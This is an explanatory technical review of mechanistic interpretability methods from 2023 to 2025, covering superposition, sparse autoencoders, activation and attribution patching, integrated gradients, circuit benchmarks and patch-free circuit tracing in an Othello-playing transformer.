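# From Sparse Feature Circuits to Circuit Tracing: The Methods of 2023 to 2025

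## Features, circuits and what circuit tracing does

Circuit tracing is a method for working out which internal steps lead a language model from a prompt to its next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer a neural network's millions or billions of trained numbers into an account of its computation that a person can follow. Researchers had tried most parts of the method in 2023 and 2024, usually on small models. Understanding that earlier work requires some knowledge of how a transformer is built, what a "feature" is, and how researchers test for causes inside a network.

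### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. In a transformer, the standard design, each token starts as a vector of numbers called its embedding. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model that much of the early work used. It then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

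$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \sum_h h^{\ell}(x^{\ell}), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell})$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ holds the vectors of all tokens on entry to layer $\ell$, and the sum runs over the layer's attention heads. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

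Because the stream is a sum, we can track each layer's contribution to it separately. If layer 2 writes to the stream through one matrix and layer 9 reads from it through another, the product of the two matrices gives the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Layer normalisation complicates this a little because it rescales the vector before each read by a factor that depends on the vector itself.

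### Attention heads and MLP layers

Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Leaving out a constant scaling, the output of a head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right)$$

The formula separates two functions. The QK circuit, given by the query-key matrices $W_Q^T W_K$, determines the attention pattern $A$, which is how much position $i$ draws on each earlier position $j$. The OV circuit, given by the output-value matrices $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies once the pattern is set. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a head that helps complete "K" with "nes" when "Israel" appears earlier in the text (the Knesset is the Israeli parliament). The QK circuit makes "K" attend back to "Israel", and the OV circuit then raises the logit of "nes".

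The split allows a technique used throughout the later work. Researchers run the model once to record every attention pattern, then run it again with the patterns frozen at those values, which makes every head a linear map. In a model with only attention layers, and with normalisation set aside, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens and can be written as a sum over paths from input to output. Because the attention patterns are taken as given, the paths show what information moved but not why the heads attended where they did.

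MLP layers do not yield to this. An MLP works on each token position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Each entry of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}} x)$ is a neuron, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If two earlier components contribute +2 and −3 to a ReLU neuron's input, the total is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. Removing the first contribution leaves the output at 0, while removing the second raises it to 2. The effect of each component depends on the other, so we can't label an arrow with a fixed effect for either. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues limited their 2021 analysis to attention-only models of at most two layers, and called their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

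### Why single neurons mix meanings

Neurons seem like the obvious parts of a network to name, and naming them partly works in vision models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, or to dog heads in any pose. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and the researchers found no subtle trait shared by all three. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they seem to be the norm in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

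The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a direction for each feature, meaning a particular combination of neurons, rather than its own neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to plot. They trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. With dense features, the model represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, when each feature is absent four times out of five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

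Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. If five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, neighbours lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. If features are rarely active, neighbours seldom fire together, and a threshold can filter out most of the false signal. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another.

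Superposition probably doesn't fully explain why neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues found that neurons can be polysemantic even without it, and they illustrate why with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, each predicting a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the second option. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also cites recent findings that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, although sparse methods can still recover local structure there. Most of the work from 2023 to 2025 still assumes that features are single directions.

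### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to learn the stock from the activations alone. The problem has a name, sparse dictionary learning, and a history: Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it in 1997 to study the visual cortex. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximate solution. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, whose units are the features:

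$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad x = \underbrace{b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i}_{\hat{x}} + \varepsilon(x)$$

The encoder matrix $W_e$ and the biases $b$ and $b_e$ set how strongly each feature is active. The decoder supplies a unit vector $v_i$ for each feature, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ misses. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i f_i(x)$$

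The first term rewards accuracy. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with the features' total activity and so pushes most of them to zero.

A made-up case shows the pieces at work. Let $x = (2.7,\ 0.8,\ 0.2)$ and $b = 0$. The dictionary contains $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $v_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, along with others that are silent here. Suppose the encoder gives $f_1 = 2$, $f_2 = 1$ and $f_3 = 0$. Then

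$$\hat{x} = 2\,(1, 0, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6,\ 0.8,\ 0), \qquad \varepsilon = (0.1,\ 0,\ 0.2)$$

The squared error is 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the penalty is 1.5, for a loss of 1.55. Switching on the third feature at 0.2 would remove 0.04 of squared error but add 0.1 of penalty, so the loss on this vector is lower with the feature off. The error can therefore contain real structure that is too weak to offset the penalty for activating its feature.

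SAEs for language models date from the autumn of 2023, though Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already published an interim report on the idea. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). To score a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from texts that activate it, had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts, and measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, SAE features scored well above neurons, random directions and standard statistical decompositions, but this advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the final layer.

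Bricken and colleagues followed in October, training SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail and argued that the typical feature in it is interpretable.

Neither group recovered everything. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer-2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with its SAE reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. Any explanation of a model in terms of such features must also account for the reconstruction error.

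### Circuits and activation patching

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a computational subgraph of a network, made up of a set of features and the weighted edges between them. Their clearest example is the curve detector in InceptionV1. Its weights from an earlier, cruder detector of the same orientation are strongly positive along the shape of the curve, so one can read the algorithm from the weights. Polysemantic neurons make this impractical. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider separately.

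A weight also leaves open whether the model uses the connection on a given input. To settle that, researchers intervene, and the basic intervention is activation patching. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate it with two inputs that differ in one letter, "The teacher" and "The teachers". They measure the model's preference for a plural verb:

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{are} \mid x) - \log P(\text{is} \mid x)$$

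First run the model on "The teachers" and store the activation $\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}}$ of one component, say a neuron. Then run it on "The teacher", overwrite that component with the stored value, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. The change in the metric is the component's indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

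The "do" marks a value the experimenter sets by hand. If the metric is −3 on "The teacher" and rises to −1 after the patch (invented figures), the effect is 2, and the neuron evidently carries information about grammatical number. An effect near zero is weaker evidence that the neuron doesn't carry this information, since a second component may serve the same function.

The patched component can also be an SAE feature. Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on two versions of a sentence with different names in it, then shifted the residual stream along chosen feature directions by the difference in those features' activity. Bringing the output close to its target took fewer edits with SAE features than with principal components, a standard statistical decomposition. But patching takes a lot of compute because every component requires its own run of the model. It also measures a component's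 total effect on the output, without separating the routes through the model that contribute to it.

### What was missing at the end of 2023

By the end of 2023, researchers could list features and test how each affected the output, but they had no general way to explain how one feature causes another. Bricken and colleagues worked on a model with a single MLP layer, where the question hardly arises. Cunningham and colleagues made a start on it. They took a feature in the last layer of Pythia-70M that promotes closing parentheses, picked 20 contexts in which it was strongly active, and removed the features of the previous layer one at a time to see which removals weakened it most. Repeating this for earlier layers gave a small causal tree. The tree records how much each removal mattered in those contexts, but not how the computation between the features works. They left tracing causal dependencies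 between features in different layers to future work.

Tracing how one feature influences another is difficult for several reasons, which compound each other. For example, a plural-noun feature in layer 3, active on "teachers", might help activate a plural-verb feature in layer 8 several tokens later. Its influence may pass through the MLPs in between, where the effect of one input depends on all the others. To reach the later token, it must pass through attention heads, where it may supply the content a head copies, change where the head attends, or both. The number of possible routes multiplies with each added layer. Even two dictionaries of 4,096 features each allow almost 17 million pairs. Many of those pairs are uninformative. In the parenthesis tree, features in successive layers often had similar meanings and directions, so an edge may show little more than one feature persisting in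 the stream.

In circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues graph these dependencies for one prompt at a time. They replace the model's MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the MLP outputs. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, and add back the reconstruction errors so that the final output matches the original exactly. The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are active features, prompt tokens, errors and candidate output tokens. An edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has the weight $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity of the source times a linear connection strength, and the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. In one example, an 18-layer model completes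 "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote the right initial in the right place, to a feature that promotes "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts by steering attention, which the graph omits. Because the replacement model could produce the same output through a different mechanism, they also perturb features in the original model and compare the results with the graph. The two mostly agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

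## Attribution patching: estimating interventions with gradients

Activation patching needs one run per component, which is manageable for a few hundred attention heads but impractical for single neurons in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. With a 1,024-token prompt, there are 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each neuron once per token, and researchers would have to patch them all again for every new pair of prompts. Attribution patching instead uses the model's gradients to estimate the effects of all these patches, which takes about as much compute as four ordinary runs.

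### The first-order estimate

Hold the input fixed and vary one activation $\mathbf{a}$. The metric becomes a function of that activation, and patching measures how much the function changes between the clean value and the patched one. If the function is nearly a straight line over that stretch, its slope at the clean value is enough to predict the indirect effect:

$$\text{IE} \;\approx\; (\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}})^{T}\, \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m \,\Big|_{\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}}}$$

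This is a first-order Taylor approximation. Suppose the neuron in the "teacher" example has activity 0.5 on "The teacher" and 1.5 on "The teachers", and the gradient at 0.5 is 1.8 (these figures are also invented). The estimate is (1.5 − 0.5) × 1.8 = 1.8, close to the true effect of 2.

Attribution patching is fast because backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the derivative of the metric with respect to every activation in a single backward pass from the output. One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives both sets of activations, and one backward pass on the clean input gives all the derivatives. The estimates then require only subtraction and multiplication, so three passes are enough for any number of components.

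The same three passes can also score edges between components. A component's input is the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so the metric's gradient with respect to each term equals its gradient with respect to the whole sum. The score for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is therefore the change in $u$'s output times the gradient at $v$'s input.

### Nanda's proposal and the test against ACDC

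Engineers had used similar formulas since 2016 to decide which parts of a network to prune. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda adapted the idea to interpretability, writing up an unfinished project from his time at Anthropic (later papers date the post to either 2022 or 2023). He estimated that in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four runs, or about 30,000 times less compute. He conceded that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch coarsely first and then more finely.

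Nanda tested the method on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, using indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The estimates agreed well with real patching for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, but were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear approximation is reliable only for small changes, and replacing an entire residual stream is a large one. Nanda therefore recommended using the method to shortlist components and then checking them with real patching. This check can correct an overestimate after one wasted run, but a component whose effect was underestimated may never be tested.

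*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, October 2023) turned the edge version into a method for finding whole circuits. The method scores every edge between heads and MLPs, sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$. The baseline was Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and others had published earlier that year. ACDC patches the edges one at a time and deletes those that change the output by less than a chosen threshold.

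The comparison used three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: IOI and Greater-Than (finishing a span of years with a later year) in GPT-2 small, and completing Python docstrings in a four-layer attention-only model. For each method, Syed and colleagues varied the cut-off and plotted the share of the known circuit's edges recovered against the share of other edges wrongly included. Edge attribution patching had the largest area under the curve on two tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, which measures how far patching moves the model's predictions from the original ones. Ranking the edges by exact patching was computationally feasible only for the small docstring model.

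Surprisingly, the estimates themselves were poor. On the docstring task, attribution scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the fitted slope of 0.531 suggested that they overstated effects by about a factor of two. But rough scores can still rank edges well. On IOI, only six edges outside the known circuit scored beyond ±0.25. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept improved the docstring result further, which fits Nanda's idea of a shortlist. I would interpret the win narrowly, because it was measured by agreement with circuits that people had found by hand, which Syed and colleagues themselves call imperfect.

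### Where the straight line fails

Attribution patching can fail even with a single neuron. Let the metric be $m = \text{ReLU}(a)$, where $a$ is −1 in the clean run and 2 in the patched run. The true effect is $\text{ReLU}(2) - \text{ReLU}(-1) = 2$, but the gradient at −1 is 0, so the estimate is $3 \times 0 = 0$. Patching in the opposite direction overestimates the size of the effect. The gradient at 2 is 1, so the estimate is −3, while the true effect is −2.

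Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to explain a network's output in terms of its inputs, uses slopes along the whole path between the two values:

$$\text{IE} = (\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}})^{T} \int_0^1 \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m\,\big|_{\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}} + t(\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}})}\, dt$$

For a single component the integral is exact, so the only error comes from approximating it with a finite number of points. Suppose we split the path from −1 to 2 into ten equal pieces and take the slope at the midpoint of each. The midpoints are −0.85, −0.55, −0.25, 0.05, and so on up to 1.85. The slope is 0 at the three negative midpoints and 1 at the other seven, so the average is 0.7. The estimate is $3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$, close to the true value of 2.

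Taking gradients at several points along the path requires a new forward and backward pass at each point. Moving one layer's activations along the path also changes everything downstream, so an exact calculation can't share those passes across the whole model. Circuit researchers use two compromises. One moves the input embeddings from the clean prompt to the other prompt and collects gradients throughout the model at each step, so the number of passes grows only with the number of steps. The other moves the activations of one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers. Marks and colleagues used the second when they applied these estimates to SAE features.

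Kramár and colleagues looked for failures of this kind in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and found two main sorts. The first occurs when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, where the softmax is almost flat, just as the ReLU was. Suppose one token's score is 6 relative to the alternatives, which gives it an attention weight of 0.998. If a patched key lowers the score to −2, the weight falls to 0.12. This is a fall of 0.88, but the estimate from the slope at 6 is only 0.02. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

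Cancellation is the other kind of failure. A component may push the output up directly while causing a later layer to push it down. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When GradDrop blocks the layer responsible for the −0.99, the estimate is the full direct effect of 1.0.

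They called the method with both fixes $\text{AtP}^*$. To compare methods, they counted the forward passes each one needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them by real patching. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components to infer individual effects, and the fixes improved it further. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts, so GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many pairs. They recommend plain attribution patching for neurons over a set of prompts. They ranked components but did not check whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate.

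*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) checks the sizes of the estimated effects on 14 combinations of model and task. It reports the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the error was 18% with attribution patching and 3% with ten-step integrated gradients run separately for each head. Errors were much larger for factual recall. In Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model, the error was 52% with attribution patching and 41% with integrated gradients. Attribution patching also misranked a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated tokens, placing it 27th in importance on IOI when its true rank was seventh.

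Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. They add the next Taylor term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{T} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the patched and clean activations and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. This takes one more backward pass per component. Splitting the path into five steps and correcting each one roughly matched integrated gradients. They could run this method on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where they estimated that integrated gradients for every head would take about 25 GPU-days per task. But a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47% on IOI in Pythia-410M. It also would not help with the ReLU neuron above, because that neuron's second derivative at −1 is zero too.

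Their diagnosis casts some doubt on repairs such as the softmax fix, which correct only the first nonlinearity after the patch. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But they left $\text{AtP}^*$ out of their error comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so its remaining error on these tasks is unknown.

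### Results on the 2025 and 2026 benchmarks

A more accurate estimate of each component need not produce a better circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, score the circuit itself. They keep a circuit $C$, set everything outside it to its values on a second prompt, and compute the faithfulness

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

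Here $m$ is the difference in logit between two answers, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference between the answers. They measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and take the area between the resulting curve and the line at 1. Lower is better. Some of the scores, including multiple-choice questions about colours and the ARC science questions, are as follows:

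| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients along inputs, edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
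| Integrated gradients along activations, edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Integrated gradients along the inputs did best on average over the full benchmark, although plain attribution patching matched or beat it in several columns. Exact patching, which all these methods approximate, produced much worse circuits than they did on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have given it too few examples because it is so slow. They also point out that it tests each edge alone, while isolating a circuit means removing thousands of edges together.

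Several newer methods keep the single backward pass but change its rules. In *RelP* (2025), Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduce relevance patching, which replaces ordinary gradients with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for passing credit back through a network's nonlinear steps. On IOI, its results were closer to those of real patching than attribution patching's were, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs, where Nanda had found the largest errors. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that relevance patching also works well for edges on the MIB benchmark.

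Joakim Edin and colleagues designed GIM, the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), to find faithful circuits. Among other things, it changes how gradients pass through the softmax. When Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of individual heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang don't count this against GIM's intended use. The result is another sign that accurate scores and faithful circuits are separate goals.

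By September 2026, a method that learns its scores by training had taken first place on MIB's public leaderboard. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a mask that keeps or replaces each component, and they vary the permitted circuit size at random during training so that one ranking serves every size. They report an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits components opposing the right answer may favor that answer more strongly than the full model does, so a score of 5.6 doesn't show that the circuit closely matches the model. Arora and colleagues also note that large circuits dominate the area. On a second measure of their own, which rewards small circuits that keep the model's answer, integrated gradients scored close to their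 method and sometimes beat it. The two methods are also mathematically related, since after one step of plain gradient descent the learned scores equal, on average, a version of integrated gradients.

### What a score leaves out

These methods don't identify what a component represents. In Nanda's IOI example, patching the residual stream shows that the information about which name occurs twice is at the second "John" until about layers 7 and 8, and then moves to the final token. That information could be a signal that the name is a repeat, or it could be the name itself, which later heads would exclude when they copy a name from the sentence. Both mechanisms would give the same patching scores, so choosing between them requires knowing what the vector encodes.

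The scores are also specific to a pair of prompts. If a component has the same activation on both, perhaps because it detects that a name should come next, the difference is zero and so is its score, even if the answer depends on it. Backup components can also mask each other's effects, as in activation patching.

An edge's score also doesn't carry over to a new input. The ReLU neuron had a slope of 0 at −1 and a slope of 1 at 2, so a component feeding into it gets no credit through that neuron on one prompt and full credit on another, even though the weights are the same. Averaging over a thousand prompts gives the typical effect on prompts of that kind, but that average isn't a connection strength fixed by the weights, so we can't use it to predict what the neuron will do on new text.

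## Othello-GPT: tracing features without patching

In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2024), He, Ge and colleagues at Fudan University proposed a way to trace circuits between readable features without patching. They split the output of every layer into SAE features, then used a single ordinary run to calculate how much each feature contributed to the features above it. They tested the method on a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, where researchers can check a feature's supposed meaning against the board.

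### Objections to patching

One objection to patching is that it can put a model into a state that no real input produces. He et al. cite *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), which compared two ways of corrupting an IOI prompt for GPT-2 small. One adds random noise to the embedding of the repeated name, and the other swaps in the other name, which leaves an ordinary sentence. An attention head in layer 0 helps with this task by attending from the second mention of the name to the first. Adding noise largely removed this attention, and patching wrongly scored the head as harmful. Swapping the name did not cause this problem. The result counts more against noise than against patching in general, and Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps. But setting a single dictionary feature to zero is not a swap, and the resulting vector may never occur on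 a real input.

Another objection is that backup behaviour can hide what an ablated component did. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the predicted token than it had in the intact model, partly compensating for the ablation. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, would have been an obvious reason for the model to learn backups, but this model was trained without it.

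He and colleagues also object that the computation needed for patching grows quadratically. They don't derive this, but presumably mean that tracing $n$ features back to $n$ lower-level features takes about $n^2$ patches. In their own comparison, their method needs on the order of $n$ passes through a single module (one attention or MLP layer) for one target feature. However, so does "direct patching", which removes a feature from the module's input and re-runs only that module. Their method therefore saves computation only over patching that re-runs the whole model. The comparison omits attribution patching, which had already made the number of runs independent of $n$. They don't claim overwhelming superiority, and recommend the method as an efficient alternative to ablating features.

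### The model and its dictionaries

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained the original Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares with no picture or description of the board. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised sequences can't explain this result, because the rate was still 0.02% for a model trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

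He et al. trained a smaller version of Othello-GPT with about 1.2 million parameters, six layers instead of eight, and a residual stream of width 128 instead of 512. They removed dropout because it encourages redundancy, which makes circuits harder to read. They report an accuracy of 99.5%, compared with 99.9% for the original.

They trained separate dictionaries on the token embeddings, on each attention layer's output and on each MLP layer's output. The residual stream is the sum of these outputs, so the vector $x$ that reaches any module is

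$$x \approx \sum_{m} \sum_{k} c_k^m\, d_k^m$$

where $m$ runs over all earlier modules, $c_k^m$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the dictionary of module $m$, and $d_k^m$ is the feature's direction. Biases and reconstruction errors make up the difference. Every term in the sum has a known origin.

Cunningham and colleagues had trained their dictionaries on the residual stream. Zhengfu He and colleagues see two problems with this. A dictionary shared by all layers has to fit activations whose distribution changes from layer to layer. Separate dictionaries for each layer give unrelated sets of directions, so feature 12 before a layer and feature 700 after it may both mean "c-3 is mine". Until someone matches them up, comparing the active features before and after the layer doesn't show what it did. A dictionary trained on the layer's output avoids this problem because its active features describe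 what the layer added.

Bricken and colleagues had trained their dictionary on the activations of the MLP's neurons. With 512 neurons and a residual stream of width 128, such a dictionary needs about 16 times as many parameters as one trained on MLP outputs with the same expansion factor. Some of its features may also have no effect on the rest of the model, because they point in directions that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero.

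The dictionaries were poor. Each had 1,024 features, but about 75% never fired, and He and colleagues suspect they set the sparsity penalty too low. In the late MLP layers, the average number of active features approached 128, the width of the residual stream. Any 128 independent directions can express any vector of that width, whether or not the directions mean anything, so sparsity did little to constrain those dictionaries. The game may be part of the reason so many features were active, since dozens of facts about a board are true at once.

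### Making every step linear

Suppose that feature $Y$ is active in some dictionary, and let $w_Y$ be the row of the encoder that detects it. If $Y$ belongs to an attention layer, head $h$ gives feature $k$ at position $j$ the following contribution to $Y$ at position $i$:

$$w_Y\, A_{ij}^h\, W_O^h W_V^h\, c_k\, d_k$$

This step is linear because He and colleagues freeze the attention pattern $A$. (They also split the attention scores behind the pattern into contributions from pairs of features.)

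Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a fixed scale and offset. Only the division prevents the output from being split into one share per feature, so the researchers treat the standard deviation as a constant. McGrath and colleagues fixed the final normalisation of their model in the same way. Fixing the standard deviation doesn't change the output on the current input, but the shares can be misleading about how the output would change if a feature were removed.

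For example, take the vector $(3, -3, 1, -1)$, where one feature supplies $(3, -3, 0, 0)$ and another supplies $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so normalization changes the third entry from 1 to 0.45, all of which is attributed to the second feature. Removing the first feature would lower the standard deviation to 0.71 and roughly triple the third entry, to 1.41, even though none of that entry is attributed to the first feature.

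MLP layers are harder. Common activation functions have the form $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, in which $\sigma(z)$ acts as a gate on the neuron's input $z$. For ReLU, the gate is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For GELU, a smoother function, it slides between 0 and 1. He and colleagues keep the gate at its value on the full input $x$ and treat the rest as linear. They call the result the Approximate Direct Contribution (ADC):

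$$\text{ADC}(c_k d_k) = w_Y\, W_{\text{out}} \big( W_{\text{in}}\, c_k d_k \odot \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x) \big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. For ReLU, the ADC equals the feature's activity times the gradient, so it matches the attribution-patching estimate of what the feature adds to $Y$ compared with setting its activity to zero. For GELU, the two differ because the gradient also includes the change in the gate.

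Consider an MLP with two ReLU neurons and two input features, A and B. The target feature adds the output of neuron 1 and subtracts the output of neuron 2.

| | From A | From B | Total input | Gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | +3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | −3 | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The target's value is 2 − 0 = 2. Only neuron 1 has an open gate, so the ADC is 3 for A and −1 for B, which add up to the target's value.

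Removing B changes neither gate and raises the target to 3, so B's effect is −1, the same as its ADC. Removing A changes both gates. Neuron 1 receives −1 and turns off, while neuron 2 receives 2 and turns on. The target falls from 2 to −2, so A's true effect is 4, but its ADC is 3. The ADC overstates A's effect through neuron 1 by 1, because the neuron's output can't fall below zero. It also misses an effect of 2 through neuron 2, which A was keeping off.

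He and colleagues recognise this second error. Their method detects features that switch on helpful neurons, but it gives features no credit for switching off harmful ones. They found a case in layer 4 where the largest contributors to a feature were two constant bias terms, and they suspect the cause is a neuron that computes "a or b" as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. When a and b are both 1, the ReLU's input is −1 and its gate is 0, so the method gives all the credit to the constant.

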